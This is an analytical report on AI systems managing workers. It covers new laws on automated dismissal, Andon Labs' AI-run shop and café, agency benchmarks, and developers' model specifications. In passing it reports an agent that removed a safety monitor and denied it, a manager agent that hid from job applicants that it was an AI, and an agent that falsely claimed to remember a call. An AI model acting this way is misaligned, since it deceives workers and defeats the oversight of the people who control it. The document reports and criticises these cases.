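California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on automated management, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected to its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a revised bill, SB 947, in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored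 the bill and that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over its costs and possible penalties. The law is due to take effect on 1 July 2027.

Unlike the European directive, the Californian law isn't limited to platforms, so it would cover Ruth if her shop were in California. Her employer couldn't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss her. If it relied primarily on one, a human would have to corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or her personnel file. She would also get a written notice describing the data used and naming someone who could explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

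The table compares the two laws at each step of an objection.

| Step | EU directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| See the reason | Explanation on request; written reasons for serious decisions | Notice that the employer relied primarily on AI, and what data it used |
| Decline | No general right to refuse without penalty | Outside its rules on discipline and dismissal |
| Alter the instruction | No individual right, but platforms must consult workers' representatives about major changes to the system | Outside its rules on discipline and dismissal |
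| Reach a human | Contact person | Contact person |
| Have the decision reversed | Review, with a reply in two weeks | A human must corroborate the decision |

Much will depend on how "primarily" is interpreted. An employer could say that the AI's score was only one of several things a manager considered, so it owed Ruth no notice or review. Ruth would find this hard to disprove without the notice the employer chose not to send. Both laws also help most with serious decisions and do little for a worker who wants to change today's route, so the employer still largely decides how much everyday discretion workers have.

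### When the reviewer just agrees

Critics of these laws can reasonably question whether a human reviewer will do more than approve what the system recommends. A reviewer who handles 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, including time to consider the worker's side. Like Ruth with her refunds, she may also fear being blamed if she overrules the software and is wrong.

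Research on software-assisted decisions gives this worry some support. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites evidence that algorithmic assistants have repeatedly failed to improve human decisions. This evidence is about assistance in general, not appeals against dismissal, but it is a reason not to assume that a person and a system will correct each other's mistakes. A reviewer who always agrees with the system could even leave workers worse off, since the company can then claim that a human made the decision.

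The Texas survey is evidence to the contrary. If platforms cleared nearly half of the workers they had deactivated, the reviews, whether by people or software, did not simply confirm the original decisions. But those reversals came after the workers had lost access to their accounts. A worker who has objected and sent evidence also gives a reviewer more to consider than a name on a list of recommended suspensions.

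The European directive tries to make reviewers independent. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This addresses reviewers' fear of being blamed, but the directive's only remedy for their shortage of time is a requirement for "sufficient human resources". The contact person who talks to Nadia need only have the authority to discuss and clarify the decision, so a platform might comply even if that person can't change it.

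According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 947 required an independent investigation, which could include witness interviews and a review of the person's actual work. If the reviewer couldn't corroborate the system's output, or found it misleading, the employer couldn't use it. This is better than asking someone to read a score and sign it, provided the other evidence is independent of the AI. If the AI's monthly scores are already in Ruth's personnel file, and her manager based his evaluation on them, the reviewer will find three documents that agree because they are all based on the same system's output.

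A case from a Californian call centre shows why the reviewer needs to see the work. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a health-care company, said her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. A reviewer who listened to her calls might notice the problem at once, but one who only compared her monthly scores would find them consistent and conclude that she was unkind to patients.

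An employer could also have reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's recommendation, as in the experiments on overreliance, and let the worker reply before the decision takes effect. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, it could mix in old cases that the system is known to have gotten wrong. The employer couldn't judge their attention from the rate of reversals alone, because a reviewer who reverses one decision in a hundred may be careless or may be checking a system that is rarely wrong. None of the laws requires such a test, but a court in a dispute under the European directive can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, which could include records of how long its reviewers spent on each case.

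Careful review takes time, and the delay sometimes does harm. If a thief has taken over Nadia's account, she would want the platform to freeze it immediately, but under the directive a person has to make that decision, even at three in the morning. A large platform can afford to keep someone on duty to do this. It can't have a person investigate every route and parcel, and Nadia wouldn't want to wait for the result. For routine instructions like these, letting her decline or change them without a penalty would help her more than a right to appeal.

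## How language models have behaved as managers

Laws on automated dismissal are written mainly for software that scores people and suspends those who fall short, but a language-model manager can also interview applicants, write the staff handbook and chat with workers about their shifts. The best-documented example is Luna, an AI agent that managed the staff of Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run small businesses, opened the shop in April 2026 and put Luna in charge.

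### A shop, a budget and a staff

Luna's task was to open a shop that made money. Andon Labs gave it a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watched the shop through security cameras and dealt with people by email and phone.

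Luna ran on Anthropic's language model Claude, but reports differ on the version. Ryan, writing for the trade publication RetailWire soon after the opening, names Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), published in August, names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have changed the model, although The Next Web still gave the older version in August. If it did, one model hired the staff and another dismissed a worker, both under the name Luna.

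Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so Luna was never their legal employer. When it launched the shop, the company said that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," adding that this was the case "For now."

*On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days into the project, says that Luna made most of its daily decisions, including changes to staff schedules, without human input. When asked whether it could fire anyone, Luna answered, "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly," and promised to work with a struggling employee first. A language model's account of how it would behave is weak evidence, but this one can be compared with what happened four months later.

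### Hiring without mentioning that it was an AI

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment website, and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web quotes its explanation that saying so in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is an odd defence, because applicants who would be deterred care whom they work for, and Luna was withholding the fact they needed to act on that preference. One person it hired told NBC News that he had been wary at first because there were so many AI scams on the site. He came away from the interview impressed and "a little jarred".

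If an applicant learns the truth before she starts, she can still turn the job down, so the harm may be small. But she might already have refused another offer, and she would have reason to wonder what else her new manager had withheld.

### Cameras, rotas and a shop that couldn't sell

After its cameras showed an employee using a phone at work, Luna wrote a stricter phone policy into the handbook, according to SUCCESS's *What an AI Boss Gets Right* (2026). The rule let staff know what Luna expected, but people tend to resent monitoring more when an employer uses it to catch them doing something wrong, and an employer that writes a rule after one sighting hasn't asked why the person was on the phone. The employee could have been answering a text from home or looking up a product for a customer.

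Luna was less attentive to the schedule. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also approved a seven-day week for one worker, which may have broken California's labour law, and granted days off even when that meant closing the shop. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna also offered to lend an employee money.

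In June two members of the psychiatry department at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited the shop and tried to buy mugs. Customers were supposed to order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorised to take cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

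The employee in this story had almost no discretion, even though no supervisor was giving orders. A shop assistant allowed to use a till could have sold the mugs in a minute.

### How the dismissal came about

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported this as Claude's first firing, but the lab's staff played a larger part in the decision than that suggests.

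Luna had written a handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. At the worker's overall rate of lateness, the third late arrival would have come at about the fourth shift, but the problem continued for months. The order of events comes from TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder.

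| What people at Andon Labs did | What Luna did |
|---|---|
| Left Luna to manage the worker | Recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass |
| Told it to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal | Found the rules and proposed only a warning |
| Pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning | Went through the whole history and recommended dismissal |
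| Reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker | |

Luna's other reasons for dismissal included misuse of the company card, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It suggested a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

The Star reports that Andon Labs also asked Luna to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." A manager who gets that question from the owners can guess which answer they have in mind. Asking what the handbook required would have revealed more about Luna's own judgement. Andon Labs acknowledges its part, describing the dismissal as one "where we had to remind her to act." Luna made a recommendation and gave reasons for it, but people raised the subject, corrected the first answer and carried out the decision.

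It is unclear how much warning the worker had. The Next Web says Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, which would fit its promise to work with a struggling employee first. But TechFeed mentions an earlier report by Andon Labs, which said that Luna and the agent running the company's café in Stockholm had issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The reports may cover different periods. If the worker received no written warning, the dismissal skipped a step in Luna's own rules.

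### Sorting Luna's acts

Few of these acts belong entirely to one style. The table classifies them by their likely effect on the people involved, because nobody can establish what Luna intended.

| Act | Style | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling applicants it was an AI | Closest to controlling | It steered their choice by withholding a relevant fact, though without pressure |
| Writing an attendance rule with a clear limit | Structuring | Staff could know what would happen and when |
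| Tightening the phone rule after seeing camera images | Structuring and controlling | The rule was clear, but it came from surveillance |
| Granting every request for leave | Supportive, then neglectful | It respected each person's wishes but sometimes left nobody to open the shop |
| Offering an employee a loan | Supportive, but could become controlling | It is harder to say no to a manager to whom one owes money |
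| Arranging extra training for the late worker | Structuring | It offered a way to improve |
| Losing the rota, and leaving staff unable to take payments | Neglectful | People couldn't plan their time or do their jobs |
| Letting 11 late arrivals pass unrecorded | Neglectful | The worker couldn't tell whether the rule still applied |
| Recommending dismissal under that rule | Structuring on paper, controlling in effect | The rule was written down, but it came back as a threat to the job after months without enforcement |

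The most common problem in this list is neglect, which the four-style model of managers calls chaos. Little in the list resembles the domineering boss that people fear from AI. Classifying managers only as supportive or controlling would miss neglect, because it involves no pressure and can be very friendly.

### Forgetting is different from forgiving

When the worker turned up late, Luna tended to reply "no worries". Luna had lost track of the rule, whereas a lenient manager giving the same reply would know the rule, decide not to apply it this time and remember having done so. The worker would have had trouble telling the difference, which only became important once somebody reminded Luna what the handbook said. Andon Market therefore shows that a manager can fail by losing track of the rules, as well as by being too harsh or too soft.

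Suppose Ruth asks her AI manager in March if she can start half an hour late on Tuesdays, when she takes her father to hospital. The AI agrees and wishes him well. By May it has lost the conversation but still has the attendance log, which shows eight late starts, so it sends her a considerately worded formal warning. The AI has treated her unfairly, even though every message it sent was supportive. She also can't easily defend herself, because the only record of the agreement was in the AI's memory.

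A language model can make a gap in its memory worse by covering it up. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American about a company he had set up with AI agents as its staff. One agent, Megan, tried to supervise a human intern. In *Welcome Aboard*, an episode of the podcast Shell Game, the intern gets cut off and calls back. Megan's memory has not yet been updated to include the first call, and it asks whether they were in the middle of something. When the intern explains, Megan answers, "I remember now," then asks for her first thoughts on a subject they have just discussed. An intern who hears that answer will reasonably believe that her manager has kept track of what they agreed.

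Unenforced rules also affect other people. Someone who always arrives on time has to open up alone when a colleague is an hour late, and learns that punctuality doesn't matter. Later, when the rule is enforced again, she may worry about which other forgotten rule she has been breaking.

The dismissed worker arguably benefited from Luna's forgetfulness. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human manager would have fired this person much sooner, and anyone who is late for three shifts out of four presumably knows that it's a problem. Neither point applies to Ruth, who had done nothing wrong and relied on what her manager told her.

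Questionnaires about felt autonomy may not detect neglect. An employee at Andon Market told the online publication Pirate Wires that the job was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna, his supervisor, "a damn near non-entity." He might rate Luna highly for freedom, much as some repair technicians in the 1989 study of office-machine managers interpreted questions about their freedom as questions about neglect.

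Some of these problems are easy to fix. Ordinary software can reliably count late arrivals, store the handbook and keep the rota, and it could prompt the language model after the third late arrival. The model would then only have to ask the worker what is going on, which ordinary software does badly. Agreements like Ruth's also need to be in writing, with a copy for the worker. None of this requires a better model, and it is a little surprising that Luna ran for months without these measures.

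### Staff who correct the AI

An agent called Mona runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and has made mistakes with stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

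The baristas knew things about the kitchen that Mona didn't, and could tell it so, apparently without getting into trouble. That gave them more say than some platform workers have. Making fun of the boss together may also have helped them feel connected to one another. But they seem to have found out about the eggs too late to stop the order, and the good-humoured shelf didn't give them the power to cancel orders. If Mona had sent them a draft of each order first, it could have used their knowledge before spending the money.

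Correcting an AI manager is also work. A barista who has to check every delivery for absurd mistakes is doing part of the manager's job, probably on a barista's pay. Checking may keep her judgement sharp in a way that pressing "approve" does not, but she could reasonably question whether the manager is useful.

People can tolerate a lot of bad direction if they are free to ignore it. A reporter at Platformer, a technology newsletter, tried a Claude-based stand-in for the editor. Only about 30 percent of its feedback was useful, but the reporter thought that was worth having because it came so fast. The real editor was still in charge, so the reporter could ignore the rest without consequence. The same feedback would be a burden to someone whose manager expected a reply to every point.

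### What a few staged cases can't show

Andon Labs looks for failures in AI systems and publishes what it finds, so it had reason to give Luna many chances to fail. The workers also knew that people at the lab were behind the agent and that their own pay was guaranteed while they worked there. The case therefore provides little evidence of how people feel when an AI controls their income. Workers afraid of losing next week's shifts might not have treated Luna as a non-entity.

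There was also no comparable shop with a human manager. Petersson's view that a person would have acted sooner is plausible but still a guess, as is his explanation of the shop's losses. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, which he blamed on excessive leniency and poor business sense. (The Hustle reports a loss of $62,000, possibly mistaking the remaining balance for the loss.) The Hustle gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months, so a stricter manager in the same premises could easily have lost money too.

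The cases are more convincing because similar weaknesses keep turning up. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes earlier agents, which ran vending machines in the offices of AI companies, as poor at long-term planning and too eager to please customers. In a related project with Anthropic, staff talked an agent called Claudius into selling them metal cubes at a loss. An agent that gives discounts to whoever asks may well grant time off in the same way. TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received.

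However, most of these agents came from one company, Andon Labs, and several ran on models from one developer. They could share a weakness because of how Andon Labs built their memory, and another company might get quite different behaviour from the same model.

### Replaying the decision with other models

As a partial test, Andon Labs gave the scenario behind the dismissal to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time. More capable models did so more consistently, although one recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The lab also tried the older GPT-4o, which was notorious for agreeing with its users too readily, after someone on social media predicted that it wouldn't fire anybody. It chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs.

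Each model was run only three times, and a model that recommended dismissal half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight. The replays also appear to start with the lateness already presented to the model, so they can't show which of the seven would have noticed it unprompted, as Luna failed to do.

The lab then ran a similar test on hiring. Luna's candidate to replace the dismissed worker had changed jobs often, and there were several other concerns. The models recommended hiring the candidate in all 21 replays, treating the many jobs as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them how the last employee had behaved, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's references but gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway. It then recommended hiring again, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays.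 The candidate was turned down only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

The models judged the candidate generously and, once prompted, were mostly harsh with the late worker. This may be because they give great weight to whatever they have just been told. A prompt about the right fit would then draw attention to the employee's faults, and a hopeful application to the candidate's strengths. If so, the prompt's writer influences the outcome more than the model's style does, and a worker would want to see the prompt as well as the explanation.

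### Scoring assistants on human agency

Larger studies have measured how language models treat their users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. It tested 25 models on 3,000 simulated user messages, covering six kinds of behaviour that it considers good for agency. The last column of the table below applies each one to a manager.

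| Behaviour | What a good answer does in the test | The same situation for an AI manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the crucial fact the user left out | A worker is late, and the manager should ask why |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts an unusual preference, such as caring about palindromes more than money | A courier prefers a scenic route to a bonus |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | A worker has misread the sick-pay rules |
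| Defer important decisions | Leaves a decision such as quitting a job to the user | The decision may be the manager's to make |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | A trainee is stuck on a task |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | The AI is already the worker's boss |

A language model marks each answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. In one test, a student asks for help understanding why a statistic keeps falling as she adds variables, but "without directly explaining it". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored ten for asking her what the statistic measures and suggesting a small experiment with random data, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero. To check the marking, Sturgeon and colleagues compared scores from four models and had 468 people judge some of the same answers.

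Support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely. Anthropic's models were the most supportive across the six behaviours combined, but they did worst at avoiding value manipulation, meaning they were the most inclined to steer users back towards conventional benefits like money. More capable models weren't reliably more supportive, and neither were models trained more heavily to follow instructions, so an employer can't assume that the newest model will be the most respectful.

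Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking, because people disagree about what supports agency. For example, a user in a hurry may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. The test of learning is also fairly easy in one respect, because the student has asked not to be told the answer. The students in the Turkish chatbot trial mostly asked for the answer outright, and a coach has to decide how to respond to such requests.

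The last column of the table shows a larger problem with applying the scores to managers. A model scores well on important decisions by refusing to make them, but an AI that assigns shifts has to decide who works on Christmas Eve. Each test also covers only the reply to a single message, so Luna's replies to the late worker might have scored quite well individually.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

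Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated method that protects users' privacy to classify 1.5 million real conversations between consumers and Claude, looking for signs that the AI could disempower the user. They counted three kinds of harm: the user might come to believe something false about the world, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

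| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but in a sample that large they amount to roughly 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. The rates were higher when people talked about relationships and how to live, and they rose over the study period. In some conversations Claude wrote an entire personal message for someone, who then seems to have sent it word for word.

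The study measured the potential for harm, because a transcript doesn't usually show what a person went on to believe or do. It also covered people who had chosen to talk to Claude and could end the conversation, which a worker can't do with a manager. If an AI with no power over people sometimes leads them to act against their own values, one that controls their shifts could presumably do so more often, but an employer can't estimate how much more from these rates.

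Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A developer that trains its models to please users could therefore unintentionally make this problem worse. In a workplace, the customer is usually the employer, so developers may instead be pressed to please employers rather than the workers their models direct. Petersson has warned that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

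A fuller test of AI managers could adapt the simulated users from HumanAgencyBench to act as staff. A model would run a small shop for a simulated month. One worker would make an agreement with it, another would break a rule, a third would refuse a task as unsafe, and the owner would ask for a rota that breaks the law. Researchers could then check whether the model kept the agreement, applied the rule to everyone, left the refusal unpunished and refused the owner's request. They should also vary the workers' reasons for the same conduct. Andon Labs' replays show that four models would dismiss a person who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but they don't show what the models would do if she was late because her bus route had closed.

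## What model character specifications say about directing people

When a worker tells a language-model manager that she was late because her bus route had closed, the model's reply depends partly on the employer's instructions and partly on how the developer trained it. Some developers publish a character specification, a document describing how they want a model to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Both documents are mainly about models that answer requests, so applying them to a model that gives people orders takes some interpretation.

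A specification describes what a developer is aiming for. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before the latest version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Model Spec is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat staff, though it is better evidence of what OpenAI intends to let employers change.

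### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a model's principals, the parties whose instructions it is meant to act on. OpenAI comes first, then developers (the businesses that build products on its models), then users. The spec also gives each of its rules one of five levels of authority.

| Level of the rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, whatever they write to the model |
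| System | Only OpenAI, for example for younger users |
| Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction |
| User | Developers or users, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Developers or users, even by implication |

OpenAI illustrates the lowest level with a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides a guideline against swearing. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec keeps the same five levels, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing it with the previous version.

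Suppose the online shop where Ruth handles refunds builds her AI supervisor on an OpenAI model. The shop is the developer, so if it tells the model to keep every refund under two minutes and Ruth asks for five, the model follows the shop's instruction, which is roughly how workplaces already operate.

It is less clear whether Ruth counts as a user at all. Luna, for instance, dealt with its staff by email and phone. When an agent opens an email with a software tool, the model receives the text as tool output, which OpenAI gives no authority. If Ruth emails that she can't work on Sunday, the model may consider that fact, but her message has no more authority as an instruction than a sentence on a website.

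| How the worker reaches the model | Her standing | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| She types into the shop's own app | User, ranked below the shop | Defaults that users can override and the shop has left alone |
| She sends an email, which the agent opens with a tool | No authority | Nothing directly |
| She appears only in an attendance log | No authority | Nothing |
| She asks ChatGPT at home how to deal with her boss | User, with no employer above her | Defaults that users can override |

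OpenAI explains that the application, not the model, sets the role of each message, so the shop's programmers decide whether Ruth is a user, probably without thinking about her rights. If the shop moves its staff from an app to email, she may no longer count as a user, even though her job and the AI's power over her haven't changed.

OpenAI's 2025 reasons for ranking developers above users also fit customers better than workers. The company wanted to give developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restricted their users too much would be "less competitive in an open market". A shopper who dislikes a chatbot can quickly buy a mug elsewhere, but Ruth would have to find another job. OpenAI also pointed out that anyone can get a transparent experience from its own consumer products, but Ruth can't use ChatGPT in place of the system that decides her shifts.

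### Human agency in the October 2026 version

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, the eighth version since May 2024. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

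This is close to what self-determination theory calls autonomy and competence. It requires more than letting people do as they like, because someone can choose freely and still become less able to act without help.

日本時事新聞 describes a new rule for GPT. If a user has said she wants to learn something and then asks GPT to do it for her, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing the task over and working on it together. It should not respond to a request for help with an unwanted lecture. This is a sensible rule for an AI coach, which could give Ruth's new colleague a quick answer while a customer waits and remind her that she had meant to learn to read the warehouse records.

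But the rule applies only if she has said so. People who don't realise they are learning less, like the students in the Turkish school, may never tell a model that they want to practise. An experienced worker like Ruth is even less likely to, because she wouldn't think to ask for practice in a skill she doesn't know she is losing.

Several memory rules would help with problems that arose in earlier AI managers. GPT should carry over preferences and corrections from past conversations so that people needn't repeat them. It should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred, and it should not claim without grounds to have stored, deleted or forgotten something. A manager that followed these rules would not tell an intern "I remember now" when it had no record of her call. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that GPT should answer questions about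 how it used such context fully and correctly. That could help Ruth find out whether an old conversation about her father's hospital visits had affected her rota, provided the model made the rota and she counts as a user.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage most relevant to a manager, which concerns the model's own judgement. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally, because it would fail in cases nobody anticipated. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would undermine human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT should raise facts the person may have overlooked and help her reflect, without treating its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people when they are being foolish,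 then letting them go ahead. In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. GPT can mention that, but the user decides whether to send it.

OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers, so it protects Ruth's employer as well as Ruth from a meddling AI. If the shop tells its AI supervisor to be stern with Ruth, GPT may ask whether the shop has considered how she will take it, but it should not soften the message on the assumption that the shop would really prefer kindness.

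### Whether an employer can switch the agency rules off

An employer can almost certainly switch off the rule about skills. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI added its guidance on supporting human agency as "defaults", and Constantin reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. In OpenAI's scheme, a developer can override a default at any of the three lower levels, and the level affects only how easily. If the rule is at the user level, the employer has to switch it off explicitly. If it is a guideline, telling the model to act like a brisk foreman might be enough, much as asking it to talk like a pirate was enough to permit swearing.

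Suppose the shop writes, "Give staff the answer at once. Do not offer to teach them." Ruth's new colleague then asks for a hint instead. The shop's instruction has higher authority than her request, so GPT should give her the answer, and she can't change the setting. GPT might still ask the shop whether it meant the rule to cover trainees, since the new version has a longer discussion of following the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and of checking when people might not endorse a request on reflection. If the shop says yes, GPT should follow the rule with trainees too.

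She also can't get around the shop's instruction by relying on what the model has inferred about her. Cornelißen points out that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Even if she had spent weeks asking careful questions about warehouse records, the shop's one-sentence instruction would outrank everything GPT had inferred from those questions.

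Employers can't remove rules at the root and system levels. In 2025 OpenAI described root rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, injure people, break laws or undermine the chain of command. The company also commits itself to a few red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the new version. One forbids using its models for "undermining human autonomy". OpenAI probably had something much larger in mind than one shop's refund team, because the phrase appears in a sentence about exclusion, manipulation and eroding participation in civic life, next to another about terrorism and weapons. Read broadly, though, it would cover an AI supervisor that frightens people out of taking breaks.

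Another commitment would have been more useful to Ruth. OpenAI promised in 2025 that people using its own consumer products should be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour and the reasons for them. It encouraged developers and the administrators of companies' ChatGPT subscriptions to do the same, but did not require it. The promise therefore does not cover a worker whose AI supervisor runs on secret instructions.

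### What OpenAI changed

The October 2025 version already aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the assistant, which it described as "a tool designed to empower users and developers". Autonomy here meant control over the software. The 2026 value concerns what people can understand and do for themselves. This is the better aim for anyone worried about deskilling, because a user can have complete control over a tool and still forget how to work without it. An update in August 2026, between the two, dealt with other matters, including relationships with teenagers, false premises and, in a new section, being clear about capabilities and limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

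In this version, OpenAI also moved a rule from the root level to the user level. The rule tells GPT to control and communicate the side effects of its actions. According to 日本時事新聞, effects on other people that go beyond what is socially acceptable now need explicit and specific permission. Mowshowitz was sad to see the move but reports the view of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already permit. That may be right for someone tidying her own files. But a worker who only receives emails from the AI is one of the "other people" rather than a user, and the relevant permission comes from her employer.

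The new value of care applies to her more directly. Under it, GPT should consider everyone its work affects, including people who appear in a task or rely on the result, and follow the social and professional norms of the setting. This would help in a good workplace, but where supervisors have always shouted, a model following local norms might treat shouting as normal.

OpenAI deleted most of its style rules at the same time, including instructions to be warm and to love humanity. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Losing warm phrasing alone probably matters little to workers, because supportive wording had weak effects in the cup-stacking experiment. His objection is stronger if a model that cares about people is also more likely to ask a worker why they were late.

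### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution ranks Claude's principals in a similar order, with Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users. Anthropic says the order isn't strict, because users have some protections that operators can't override.

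Claude should treat an operator much like a relatively trusted employer, and should generally follow an instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even if the reason isn't stated. An AI supervisor built on Claude is therefore roughly like a middle manager who passes on the owner's decisions without demanding a justification for each, but would refuse to cheat the staff.

The constitution lists things Claude should do for users regardless of what an operator wants. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming she counts as a user.

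| Protection that an operator can't remove | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Tell users what it can't help with | If Claude can't change her shift, it says so, and she can look for a human who can |
| Give basic safety information when life is at risk | It tells her to leave if she smells gas, even in the middle of a shift |
| Never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks | She can find out what is supervising her |
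| Not manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency or threats | It doesn't invent a deadline to hurry her |
| Not help with illegal action against users | It doesn't allocate the worst shifts by age or sex where that is unlawful |
| Not demean users in ways they would not want | It doesn't shame her over nine double payments |

These protections rule out most of the four-style model's domineering approach but leave much of its demanding approach available. An operator can have Claude give orders without reasons, offer no choices and refuse to discuss the rota. The protections do not require Claude to help Ruth keep a skill, and they would not have prevented neglect, which was Luna's most common failing.

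If Ruth is only someone Claude emails, she isn't a principal, and Claude should treat her instructions as information. Anthropic still wants Claude to show decency and care towards such people, and counts refusing to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional. Claude should therefore be honest with her whatever her status, so her classification matters less than it does in OpenAI's ranking. But she has no clear claim to the rest of the list. For instance, Claude would have no specific duty to tell her that it can't change her shift, and she might wait all week for an answer.

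Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should give her a different kind of help. By this test, Ruth can let Claude do her arithmetic, but she might not endorse losing the ability to read a warehouse record if she knew it was happening.

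At work, though, the shop may have decided that Claude reads the records, and Ruth's opinion doesn't change that. Anthropic asks Claude to respect both an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions and a user's right to decide matters within her own purview. Much of the conflict between managers and staff is about where that purview ends. What Ruth does on her break is plainly her business, but whether she may take it at noon is debatable.

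### From advice to direction

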